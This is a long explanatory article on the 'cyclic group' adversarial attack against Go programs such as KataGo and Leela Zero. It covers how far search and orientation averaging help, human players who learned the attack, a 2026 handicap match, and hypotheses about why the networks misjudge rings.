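The values of b, σ² and ρ can differ widely between kinds of positions. On ordinary positions the bias should be small, because training on game results pulls the average prediction towards the average result. Disagreement between orientations on ordinary positions, as in the Leela Zero example, is weak evidence about positions that an adversary has selected.

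An attacker's search method also affects which errors it finds. The genetic algorithm that Fluri and colleagues used on a chess program selected for positions that the program evaluated differently after a half turn, so it found errors that depend on orientation. Training an adversary against a program that picks its orientations at random should instead favor errors that appear in every orientation, because a trap that works in all eight wins more games than one that works in only some.

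### KataGo's losses as a test of averaging

Wang and colleagues describe averaging over orientations as KataGo's default behaviour, both at the root of the search and when it plays without search. But they don't report how many orientations they used, and the default in *gtp_example.cfg* is one, which means no averaging at the root. Their results therefore don't show that averaging has failed.

Without search, KataGo lost all 2,048 games against the finished cyclic adversary, counting those with and without the passing defence. If it averaged all eight orientations, the full average failed in every game. If it used one random orientation per move, the losses suggest that all eight were wrong. If exactly one orientation would have produced a saving move at the last chance in some games, KataGo would have drawn that orientation, and escaped, in about one in eight of them. With no wins in 2,048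 games, its true win rate is probably below 0.15%, which would limit such games to about 1.2% of the total.

This argument is incomplete, because a rescue may take several correct moves in a row, and KataGo would then have to draw a helpful orientation each time. It also concerns only one network and an adversary trained specifically to beat it. Still, 2,048 straight losses are hard to explain if KataGo makes the mistake in only some orientations.

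The games with search test the value head, because the search already averages its evaluations over random orientations. If orientation-dependent errors are independent, averaging over a branch of 1,000 positions reduces them to about 3% of their usual size. KataGo still lost 97.3% of its games to the adversary at 4,096 visits, so errors that vary with orientation are very unlikely to be the main cause.

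Before neural networks took over, Go programs evaluated a position by quickly playing it out to the end many times. *Analyzing Simulations* (2013), a study of the program Fuego on 9×9 boards, offers a similar hypothesis, that avoiding systematic bias in these quick games matters much more than keeping their errors small.

The version of the adversary's search that models KataGo's averaging did no better at 4,096 victim visits than the simpler version that ignores it. This is consistent with a mistake common to all orientations, but a different result was unlikely even without such a mistake. If the simpler version also runs the victim's network in a random orientation, as KataGo does by default, it samples a move from that orientation's policy, so each move's overall probability is exactly its average over the eight orientations. The two versions then differ only when the search returns to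 a position, because it reuses the policy from the first visit.

The simpler version was also already winning about 96% of its games against this victim, which left little room for improvement. With about 150 games per setting, a difference of up to five percentage points could be chance. Both versions modelled KataGo as playing without search, which is probably a much bigger mistake than ignoring the averaging.

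Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would run a set of cyclic positions through the network in all eight orientations and compare its answers with the true results. Nor does anyone seem to have played the same adversary against KataGo with one orientation at the root and then with eight. Either experiment would take little compute. For now, the evidence that the orientations share the error comes from the games, and it is strong for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked and much weaker for any other.

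### A million visits and more

Unlike averaging, search can play the attack out until the stones are captured, and the position then no longer contains the ring that the network misjudges. Wang and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving KataGo far more visits than anyone uses in practice, while keeping the adversary at its usual 600.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary | 95% confidence interval |
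| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The drop from 97.3% is real, but the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, since each figure comes from 50 games. An appendix to the same paper gives 76.7% for what looks like the ten-million-visit match. No number of wins in 50 games gives that percentage, so it presumably comes from a different sample.

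Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues used 10 parallel search threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. More threads tend to make a program weaker at the same number of visits, so a single-threaded KataGo might have done somewhat better.

The improvement is small for that much computation. The adversary's Elo lead fell from about 620 points at 4,096 visits to about 165 at ten million, or roughly 40 points for each doubling of KataGo's search. Search helps far more against other KataGo networks. Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points to an older KataGo network, or nearly 150 per doubling. Their estimate is an extrapolation, and 50 games give only a rough measure of the adversary's lead at ten million visits. But even the end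 of that lead's confidence interval most favourable to KataGo gives only about 50 points per doubling.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness by comparing how fast a program's win rate rises with more search against an adversary and against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the win rate rises much more slowly against the adversary, the extra search isn't correcting the program's mistakes. Networks retrained to resist the attack failed this test too against the strongest new adversaries, though not against all of them.

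Evaluating every position in all eight orientations would leave a program with an eighth as many visits in the same time, a loss of three doublings. By the same figures, that would lower its strength by roughly 120 rating points against the adversary and 440 against ordinary opponents. The averaging would mainly remove error that random orientations already reduce.

### Replaying the decisive moments

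Wang and colleagues give three reasons why the adversary might win less often when KataGo searches more, even if KataGo judges cyclic groups no better. The adversary models KataGo as playing without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. A KataGo with ten million visits also differs from the opponents the adversary trained against, which never used more than 131,072. And a program that searches more might form fewer cyclic groups without being any better at saving them.

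An adversary can do worse when it doesn't fully model KataGo's search. An older version of the adversary, trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits, did worse as KataGo's search increased, but won all its games when the adversary simulated that search in full.

To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues took fixed positions and varied only KataGo's search. A Go expert on the team chose ten games that KataGo had lost to the older adversary with 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. The expert picked games where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. KataGo then searched each position again with up to 500,000 visits. A move counted as inconclusive if it only postponed the decision, for example by making a threat that the opponent had to answer.

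The expert also looked at six positions from games in which KataGo's last chance came only three moves before the capture. One would expect a deep search to find such a short sequence easily.

| KataGo's visits | Ten chosen positions: correct | Inconclusive | Losing | Six three-move traps: correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
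| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

So search improves KataGo's moves in these positions as well as its win rate, but the amount of search needed is a bit discouraging. KataGo needed 50,000 visits to solve any of the three-move traps, although it is superhuman in ordinary play at a few hundred. It failed to solve one trap at 500,000 visits and again at a million, then found the right move at 2.5 million.

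Sixteen positions are a small sample, and search is partly random. In one of the ten, KataGo found the winning move at 50,000 visits, chose an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to the winning move at 250,000. All the positions come from games that KataGo lost, so they can't be used to estimate how often it gets into such positions.

### Why the capture is hard to find

A three-move trap can take more than a few dozen visits to find, because KataGo's search follows its own policy head for both players instead of trying every relevant three-move sequence. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, its policy probably gives little weight to moves that defend or attack it, so the search spends most of its visits elsewhere on the board.

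Averaging the values in a branch makes this worse. Suppose, in another invented case, that the network rates every position before the capture at 0.97 for KataGo and every position after it at 0. Until the search reaches the capture, the branch stays at 0.97, whether it contains a thousand positions or a million. If 1% of its positions come after the capture, the average falls to 0.96, and at 10% it falls to 0.87. Once the search has found the capture, it follows that line more often because it is good for the opponent, and the estimate can then drop quickly. More visits therefore help mainly by letting the search reach the capture.

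If the search has to consider about three moves at each turn, two extra moves before the capture multiply the work by nine. With five moves per turn, they multiply it by 25. An adversary trained against deeper search can therefore respond by setting traps that take more moves to complete.

Some evidence suggests that this happened. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that the older adversary had won against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 25 that the fully trained one had won against KataGo with ten million. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture until the earliest point at which the capture could happen, including any delaying moves KataGo played. The mean was 6.36 moves (standard deviation 2.87) in the 1,600-visit games and 8.36 (standard deviation 2.69) in the ten-million-visit games. If the true means were equal, a difference at least this large would arise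 about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.0143).

Part of the difference may come from selection, since KataGo at ten million visits probably escapes the short traps, leaving only the long ones among its losses. Wang and colleagues mention this, but argue that the effect must be small because the adversary still wins 76.7% of the games. It could be larger than they suggest. Six of the 25 games with less search had a gap of only three moves. If deeper search had turned those six into wins for KataGo, which is about the share of games it won at ten million visits, the mean for the other 19 would be 7.42. This would account for about half of the difference, and in samples this small the other half could be chance. It is plausible that deeper search would have won those six games, because ten million visits were enough to solve the hardest of the three-move traps. The figures therefore show that the attacks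 that beat deep search are longer, but not how much of the extra length is due to what the adversary learned.

In the most extreme test, Wang and colleagues took five random games that the adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits. They again went back to the last position in each game where KataGo could still win, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five positions. At the speed of the ten-million-visit games, one billion-visit search would take more than four days. The positions are probably harder than average because they came from games KataGo lost at a million visits, but the test still shows that search was not a complete defence on any hardware available at the time.

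Extra search increases the computation an attacker needs for training, because each game against the victim takes more computation to play. But the attacker only has to train once, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game.

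## Can people beat the strongest programs this way?

Yes, a strong amateur learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. He won even after giving a top KataGo bot nine handicap stones. The programs are still far ahead in ordinary play. The world's top-ranked player won two games out of three against KataGo in July 2026, but he received two handicap stones in each.

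### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine is the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team. According to a February 2023 LessWrong post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which draws on American rating records, he was a 6-dan amateur when he played actively, a level the post compares to international master in chess. He was not a professional, but very few amateurs are that strong.

His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customized KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the KGS server. Wang and colleagues don't give its visit count, but KGS ranked it 9 dan.

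| Opponent | Visits per move | Handicap Pelrine gave | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JBXKata005 | not stated | none | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | not stated | 3, 5 and 9 stones | won at every handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 | none | won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | none | won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | none | won 6 of 9 |

He won 14 of 15 games against the KGS bot, which gives a 95% confidence interval for his true win rate of 68% to almost 100%. *Human games* reports that he captured the cyclic group even in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The two wins at 100,000 visits show that the attack can succeed against that much search, but not how often. The KataGo network in that game was a new one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and the researchers expected it to be at least as strong as the network their adversary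 had attacked.

Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The sample is small (the true win rate could be anywhere from 30% to 93%), but the result is far above the 6% that the trained adversary managed at up to 40,000 visits. Since Pelrine didn't rely on KataGo's network to predict replies, this supports the earlier suggestion that the adversary did poorly against Leela Zero mainly because Leela Zero's replies were harder for it to predict.

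### How he did it

Pelrine followed three stages, while also keeping an eye on the score.

1. Build a small group inside the area the program controls, and let or lure the program into surrounding it. The surrounding stones form the cyclic group.
2. Surround the ring from outside. The encirclement can be loose at first, as long as the ring can't break out to the rest of the board.
3. Make the capture certain before the program reacts. The LessWrong post advises filling the ring's liberties even when an ordinary count says that the attacker will lose the race, because the program will often play elsewhere instead of defending.

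The post recommends starting with an inner group that has barely enough space to live, but adds that dead stones in the program's territory can also work, as they did for the adversary.

Wang and colleagues published key positions from four of the games. Pelrine's timing was similar in all of them.

| Game | Inner group or frame in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
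| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine stones | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

In the KataGo game, Pelrine had arranged the stones by move 95 so that filling the last gap in the ring was KataGo's best move. Completing a ring can therefore be correct, and the program's mistake is leaving the ring undefended later. Leela Zero could still have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups surrounding it. In the game without a handicap on KGS, the bot could no longer save its ring by move 189, although the ring still had several liberties. The bot played on for almost 50 moves before resigning.

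The nine-stone game was harder to set up because the bot's handicap stones surrounded the inner group from the start. Pelrine's encirclement had many defects, and the bot could easily have made its ring live or captured key attacking stones, but it did neither. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or computer.

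Judging by komi, nine stones give a lead of more than 100 points. Komi of about 7 points makes up for moving second, a disadvantage of half a move, so a whole extra move at the start is worth about 14 points. Under area scoring, every point of the board that passes from one player to the other changes the margin by two. To overcome a lead of 110 points, Pelrine therefore had to take more than 55 points of the board, about 15% of it, counting the ring, the area inside it and any territory that depended on it. A big enough ring can provide that in one capture, but he could still lose if he didn't keep enough of the rest of the board.

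### Other players and other programs

Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack successfully against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Sai is an open-source program descended from Leela Zero, and FineArt is a strong program from the Chinese company Tencent. The paper gives no win rates or visit counts for these games, so they show that the attack can work on several programs but not how reliably it does.

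There were earlier signs of this. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one of the paper's authors pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which KataGo, FineArt and another Chinese program, Golaxy, all misjudged positions with cyclic groups. The same Bilibili user also appeared to have beaten KataGo while giving it nine stones, as Pelrine had. Misjudging a prepared position doesn't prove that an opponent can force that position in a game, so the later wins against FineArt are stronger evidence than the video. For Golaxy, the video shows only that it misjudged such positions.

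### Copying the opponent's moves

A person could also try Mirror Go, a simple recipe that needs much less skill. In the classic version, White copies every black move, rotated half a turn around the centre. If this continues until the board is full and Black gets the centre point, which has no counterpart, Black has 181 points and White has 180. With a komi of 7.5, White wins by 6.5 points. Black can instead open on the centre point and copy White from then on, but the count is again 181 to 180, so Black loses after komi.

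White's version has a known refutation. Black can take the centre at any time, and White can't copy that move. *A mirror tale* is a forum post about a 9×9 game with a komi of 6.5. In it, the player with White explains that copying works as long as the centre point is worth no more than 6 points, so White should stop before it is worth more. Black therefore tries to make the centre valuable. In the forum thread *What about mirror go?*, a 5-dan player suggests doing this early, or starting ladders, and says it gets harder later. Ladders work because two mirrored chases can meet in the middle, where Black is a move ahead.

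KataGo can refute mirror play, at least with some help from code written for that purpose. A player who tried copying its moves as White reported in *Mirror Go as white* that the game stayed even for a very long time while KataGo built up a capturing race worth about 100 points. KataGo then won the race by taking the centre, which connected its stones and gave them an eye that White's stones lacked. Wu replied that the code pushes KataGo gently towards this kind of plan, and much more strongly in harder cases, such as when Black mirrors and also receives the komi. The code is off during analysis because it distorts the reported win rates.

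Wang and colleagues tested a different version, which reflects each move across one of the board's long diagonals. If KataGo plays on that diagonal, the copying player reflects the move across the other one. If the mirrored point is taken, it plays the nearest legal move. This version should be easier to break than the classic one, because the diagonal has 19 points and the centre is only one. It very occasionally beat the latest KataGo network with the passing defence, and it was the only one of four scripted attacks that ever beat an earlier network with that defence. It didn't work well against the latest network without the defence once KataGo had a little search.

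Mirror Go relies on the board's symmetry, but it doesn't exploit a failure of equivariance. Rotating the board maps Black's stones onto White's, so the position is symmetric only if the colours are swapped too. Even a perfectly equivariant network would still have to find the move that breaks the pattern, though it has most of the game to do so. Wang and colleagues similarly explain that some generally good move usually happens to break the mirror, and that Mirror Go wins on the rare occasions when none comes up in time. The cyclic attack is much more reliable because it targets a position that the network misjudges for many moves in a row.

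### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He took Black with two handicap stones in each game.

| Date | Handicap | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 July | two stones | KataGo won by resignation |
| 19 July | two stones | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | two stones | Shin won by 11.5 points |

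Edaily's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) reports that the handicap was two stones in the first game and could change between games. It stayed at two stones in the second game, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and in the third, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

The time limits favoured Shin as well. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and according to Yangcheng Evening News it had to stop calculating while he thought.

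The match reports don't give the KataGo network or its visit count. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* (2026), a news brief on the second game, says the program ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which would probably allow tens of thousands of visits in 20 seconds. But the hardware is uncertain, because a language model wrote the brief, and the brief places the game at the Korean Go association while other reports place the match in a television studio.

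The reports contain no sign that Shin used a cyclic attack. In the second game he chose Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long and complicated corner sequence that Go programs used to misplay. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo's developers fixed this by adding many of its variations to the training, though *gtp_example.cfg* still has an option, off by default, to avoid a sequence of this name because some networks misjudge it. According to Yangcheng Evening News, Shin aimed to fill a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that the opening had gone to plan, but that at one point in the middle game he had thought he was losing. The third game was a quiet contest over territory. Shin therefore seems to have won by protecting his lead rather than by tricking the program.

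The Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that he started the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. He won by 11.5 points, so KataGo gained about 7 points on him. In the second game it gained 12 to 14 points, depending on which report's estimate of the handicap one uses. These figures may exaggerate the difference in skill, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety, but they suggest that he would have lost both games without the handicap.

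Several headlines left out the two-stone handicap. The headline of Seoul Shinmun's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) called Shin the first human to break through the KataGo wall. The article's text mentions the two stones and makes a narrower claim, that this was the first human win in an official game. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) doesn't mention the stones either, and the article calls him the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had beaten KataGo without a handicap more than three years earlier.

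### Ke Jie on playing badly

In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now more or less beat the best programs. Sanyan Caijing's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his explanation that players win by pretending to be stupid and playing chaotic moves, so that the program follows along and gradually wears itself out. He said researchers first did this with a very weak AI and then found that people could do it too, even when giving the program nine stones. He called this exploiting a bug, not winning by real strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

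He was probably describing the cyclic attack, since the weak AI, the human imitators and the nine stones all match it, although the report doesn't mention rings. His advice would fail if taken literally. Wang and colleagues' random players were as chaotic as possible, and they stopped winning once KataGo had 4 visits. Pelrine's moves look odd to an opponent who doesn't know the plan, but each helps set up a particular capture.

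His claim about AlphaGo is plausible because the attack works on several similarly built programs, but nobody outside DeepMind can test it. He also didn't say which current programs he meant, and this matters because KataGo's training has included cyclic positions since December 2022.

### Are these programs superhuman?

The LessWrong post about Pelrine's wins started a dispute over what to call such programs. Its original title said that Go had been "unsolved". Commenters objected that Go on a full-size board had never been solved, because a game is solved only when its result under perfect play is known. The author changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, and commenters then argued about the word "superhuman".

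One argument for still calling KataGo superhuman is that no professional has a realistic chance against it on even terms. The best of them lost a game even with a two-stone handicap and five hours to think. People had also trained with KataGo and used it to analyse their games for years without discovering the flaw, until a program trained to beat it found one. One commenter compared this to building a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and querying it millions of times to find a way to beat him. If someone then memorized the result and won, it would be debatable whether that person or the computer had beaten Carlsen. On this view, Pelrine's wins show that a program can find a weakness in another program and that a person can then learn to exploit it.

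The post's author replied that all preparation works like this. Players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and a chess player who studies an opponent's games with a computer, or learns a winning line from a friend or a book, still gets credit for the win. Pelrine's case is stronger than that of a memorized line, because he had no fixed sequence to repeat. He had to adapt the plan to every game, and to programs the adversary had never trained against. The same commenter had first suggested that the flaw might be peculiar to KataGo, but withdrew this after hearing about the results against other programs.

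The comparison with Carlsen also leaves out the KGS bot's failure to adapt. A human champion who lost a huge group this way would be on guard in the next game, but the bot lost to the same plan 14 times in 15 games. The plan depends on a mistake that a beginner might avoid.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two claims are separated. In the notation used earlier for exploitability, u(σ, π) is the average result of a player σ against the program π. One can call π superhuman if u(σ, π) is negative for every human playing ordinary Go, or only if

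max u(σ, π) < 0,

where the maximum runs over every strategy that a person can carry out unaided. KataGo clearly meets the first standard. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games give an average of about 0.87 against the KGS bot, so that program fails the second by a wide margin.

The first standard is the usual one, and it is the right one for someone who wants a training partner or help analysing games. Meeting it doesn't show that no human could beat the program regularly, though people often infer this. That claim depends on the second standard, which is much harder to verify because a program can appear to meet it for years until somebody finds the right strategy.

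## Why do the networks misjudge cyclic groups?

The most likely reason is that the networks learn a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe, and the shortcut fails when the group closes into a ring. Rings are so rare in the training games that training does little to correct the error. Nobody has found the shortcut inside a network, so its details are still a guess. Convolution may make the problem worse, but a strong program that doesn't use convolution has the same weakness.

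### What needs explaining

KataGo often puts its chance of winning above 99% until one move before it loses the ring, although the danger is easy to see. Tseng and colleagues point out that in most of the cyclic attacks they studied, the victim could have captured the adversary's stones inside the ring first. Those stones have few liberties and the adversary can't defend them, so an amateur would almost always capture them in time.

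The error depends on whether the stones form a closed ring. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions in which changing the colour of one or two stones opens or closes a ring. The best next moves and the safety of every group stay the same, and the score changes by a point at most. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluate the two boards very differently.

An explanation also has to apply to programs other than KataGo. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports tests in which Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent copy of AlphaZero) misjudged positions with rings as badly as KataGo did.

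### Counting around a ring

Wu's hypothesis starts from how information moves through a convolutional network. A 3×3 filter covers only a point and its immediate neighbours, so each layer can carry information only one point further, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. To count the liberties of a long group, a network could keep a running total at each stone for each direction and pass these totals along the group.

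Let e(s) be the number of liberties next to stone s. The total that passes from s to a neighbouring stone t is then

m(s→t) = e(s) + Σ m(u→s),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of s in the same group, leaving out t. The count at s is e(s) plus all the totals that arrive there. If the group is shaped like a tree, with branches but no loops, each liberty reaches each stone by exactly one path, and the count is right. (A liberty that touches two stones of the group needs a correction.) In a ring the totals keep going round, and each lap adds the same liberties again.

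Here is an invented illustration. Sixteen black stones form the outline of a 5×5 square, and white stones block the inside. The ring has four liberties, one outside the middle of each side. Going clockwise from one corner, the stones are:

corner → plain → liberty → plain → corner → plain → liberty → plain → (the same eight again) → back to the first corner

If we change the opposite corner stone to white, the ring becomes an open chain of 15 stones, still with four liberties. The stones inside are still shut in, because stones don't connect diagonally. The rule gives these counts at the first corner.

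| Layers | Count in the open chain | Count in the ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 |

The ring's count is correct after eight layers, but the computation has to continue because longer groups need more layers. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks, normally with two convolutions each, which is enough for information to travel around this ring several times.

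To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. Code that searches a graph without marking the points it has visited has the same problem when the graph contains loops, although it works on trees. Marking points takes extra memory, which in a neural network uses capacity that could serve other purposes. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety isn't obvious for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common and need only a few layers, so networks learn them well.

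The post's author objected that miscounting can't fully explain the errors, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, since KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring. Wu had edited many of the misjudged positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the error consistently disappeared. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

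Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right, but had no direct evidence of the counting rule. Two observations suggest that the account is incomplete.

KataGo doesn't have to count every liberty itself, because ordinary code marks groups with one, two or three liberties in its input. When a ring is one move from capture, the input shows that it has almost no liberties left, yet the win estimate is often still high. The network may also be miscounting eyes. If it counted one eye twice, the group would appear to have two eyes, and a group with two eyes is safe however few outside liberties it has. Wu seems to have considered this, because the practice positions Wu had made for KataGo in December 2022, about two months before setting out this account, varied the number of eyes as well as liberties.

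The ring doesn't have to be complete. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone still missing. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries used rings held together by bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap that the opponent can't cut through in one move. If the network passes totals around such a ring, it must treat stones that are certain to connect later as already connected. This is a natural extension of the hypothesis, since human players do the same, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

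Researchers could test Wu's explanation directly with a probe, a small model trained to estimate one quantity from a network's internal values. They could train it on the liberty counts of ordinary groups and then apply it to rings. If Wu is right, the probe's count for a ring should be too high, grow from layer to layer, and drop when changing one stone breaks the ring. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

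### What changes inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues ran their pairs of positions through KataGo's network without search and compared the activations, the values that each layer computes. They did not look for a liberty count. In two of the pairs, one made by hand and one from a real game against KataGo, the ring was already dead. In a third pair, adapted from one of the adversary's games, the ring was alive. As a control, they made a similar change on a board where the ring was already broken.

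The clearest difference appeared in layer 26, a little over halfway through the network. Two or three of its 256 channels (maps of the board) differed across the whole board between a position with a ring and one without. The same channels differed less strongly when the ring was alive, and they did not differ in the control. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable.

The researchers also compared nine versions of the network from different stages of training. Two of these had been trained on positions with rings. On one such position, the newer of the two differed from the attacked network in the same channels of layer 26. But the two networks began to diverge in earlier layers, gradually after layer 11 and more sharply around layers 21 and 22. Layer 26 may therefore show the effect of the mistake more clearly than its cause.

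A channel that changes across the whole board could simply reflect the network's estimate of who is winning, since that estimate also changes when the ring breaks. The pair with the living ring is some evidence against this, because there the victim is really ahead with or without the ring. But that is only one pair of positions, and the researchers didn't test whether altering the channels changes the evaluation, which would show whether the channels contribute to the error or only reflect it.

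Methods for this kind of work have since improved in chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks Leela Chess Zero's computation into interpretable features, traces how they lead to a move, and checks these paths by changing features and observing the effect. No one appears to have done this for rings in Go. A comment under the LessWrong post mentions a group that worked on a liberty-counting problem in early 2023 but didn't get very far.

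### Is convolution to blame?

All the programs known to be vulnerable in 2023 used convolutional networks, and Wu's account relies on information moving one point per layer. Each layer of a transformer can pass information directly between any two parts of the board, including opposite sides of a ring. Wu made no prediction about other designs and said a transformer might or might not be vulnerable.

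Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer that divides the board into 2×2 patches. They kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and trained the program from scratch on its own games, so it could not have learned the error from a convolutional network's games. They started with 4 layers, then moved to 8 and then 16. Training took 563 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor.

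With 32,768 visits, the program has an estimated Elo rating of 3,863, just below the highest any human has reached (3,877). *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, reports three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. The program beat Yilun Yang, lost to Ryan Li after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening, and then won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

It still loses to the cyclic attack.

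| Adversary | Transformer's visits | Games won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original, trained only against KataGo | 512 | 2.5% |
| The same one, trained further against the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The extra training took 409 V100 days, somewhat less than the transformer's training. Including its earlier training against KataGo, though, the adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer. The result shows that the weakness exists, but not that it can be found from scratch with little computation.

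In one of the adversary's wins, the transformer captured the stones inside the ring, as an amateur would. The adversary then built a new group in the same space and captured the ring 80 moves after losing the first group. Pelrine also beat the program by hand with a cyclic attack, giving the stones surrounding the ring plenty of liberties so that the program would have had to detect the danger early to save the ring.

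The adversary also won often on 13×13 boards, and the researchers constructed an 11×11 position with a ring that the program misjudged with 512 visits. These results are evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to analyse a whole 19×19 board, because the program should then do better on smaller boards, where a ring covers less distance. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

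The experiment shows that a program can have this weakness without convolution, but it doesn't refute the broader idea of a shortcut that works on trees and fails on rings. A transformer can compare distant stones directly, but it still has to determine which of them are connected, and it may learn to do so step by step. Language models, which are also transformers, do poorly on a related task. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a language-based Go program on pairs of positions in which the same move gives atari in only one. The program judged both positions correctly in 14.6% of pairs, and the paper suggests that it may have trouble tracking the liberties of larger groups.

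Tests of a hybrid network suggest that convolution accounts for a larger share of the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu (not KataGo's developer) and colleagues compared two ten-block networks. One used only convolution, while the other replaced three of its blocks with transformer blocks. The researchers trained both on the same million games between strong human players, then tested them on 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had made KataGo form a ring.

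| Measure | Convolution only | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error in predicting who ends up owning the stones | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary, starting with a ring on the board | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

Ownership runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a network that predicted 0 everywhere would have an error of 1. The hybrid's error on the rings was about that large, while the convolutional network's was higher because it strongly predicted the wrong owner. The hybrid's better results on ladders, which also depend on distant stones, suggest that it handles long-range connections better in general.

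The large fall in losses is only limited evidence that the hybrid is more robust. The 720 games per network came from only 24 starting positions, and the hybrid is also the stronger player overall, which may explain some of its extra wins. More importantly, nobody trained a new adversary against it. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against the pure transformer at 512 visits, yet the transformer turned out to be very vulnerable.

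KataGo now offers transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an August 2026 notice from a game-analysis service, reports that the new network is much stronger at the same number of playouts and misreads complicated fights less often. The notice doesn't mention cyclic groups, and there seem to be no published attacks on these networks yet.

### Rare positions and self-play

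With convolution ruled out as the root cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate. Self-play can reinforce a mistake about rings. Suppose the network wrongly rates a ring as safe. The ring's owner doesn't defend it, and the opponent, which uses the same network, doesn't attack it. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the value head receives another example in which the ring was safe. Only an opponent that evaluates the ring differently would regularly expose the error.

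The rarity of cyclic groups makes this worse. Suppose one training position in 10,000 contains a misjudged ring, with a squared error of 0.98. Judging all such positions perfectly would reduce the average squared error by only about 0.0001. Training will favour a small improvement on ordinary positions if it reduces the average by more.

The transformer experiment gives this explanation some support. The program's weakness appeared early in training and did not appear to fade as the program got stronger. When the researchers switched to a larger network with random initial weights, the adversary's win rate dropped, then quickly rose again as the new network learned from the smaller one's games. A small convolutional network, trained by self-play for comparison, also developed the weakness, at a lower playing strength than the transformer. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained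 against the transformer, which means the adversary wasn't exploiting a quirk of transformers.

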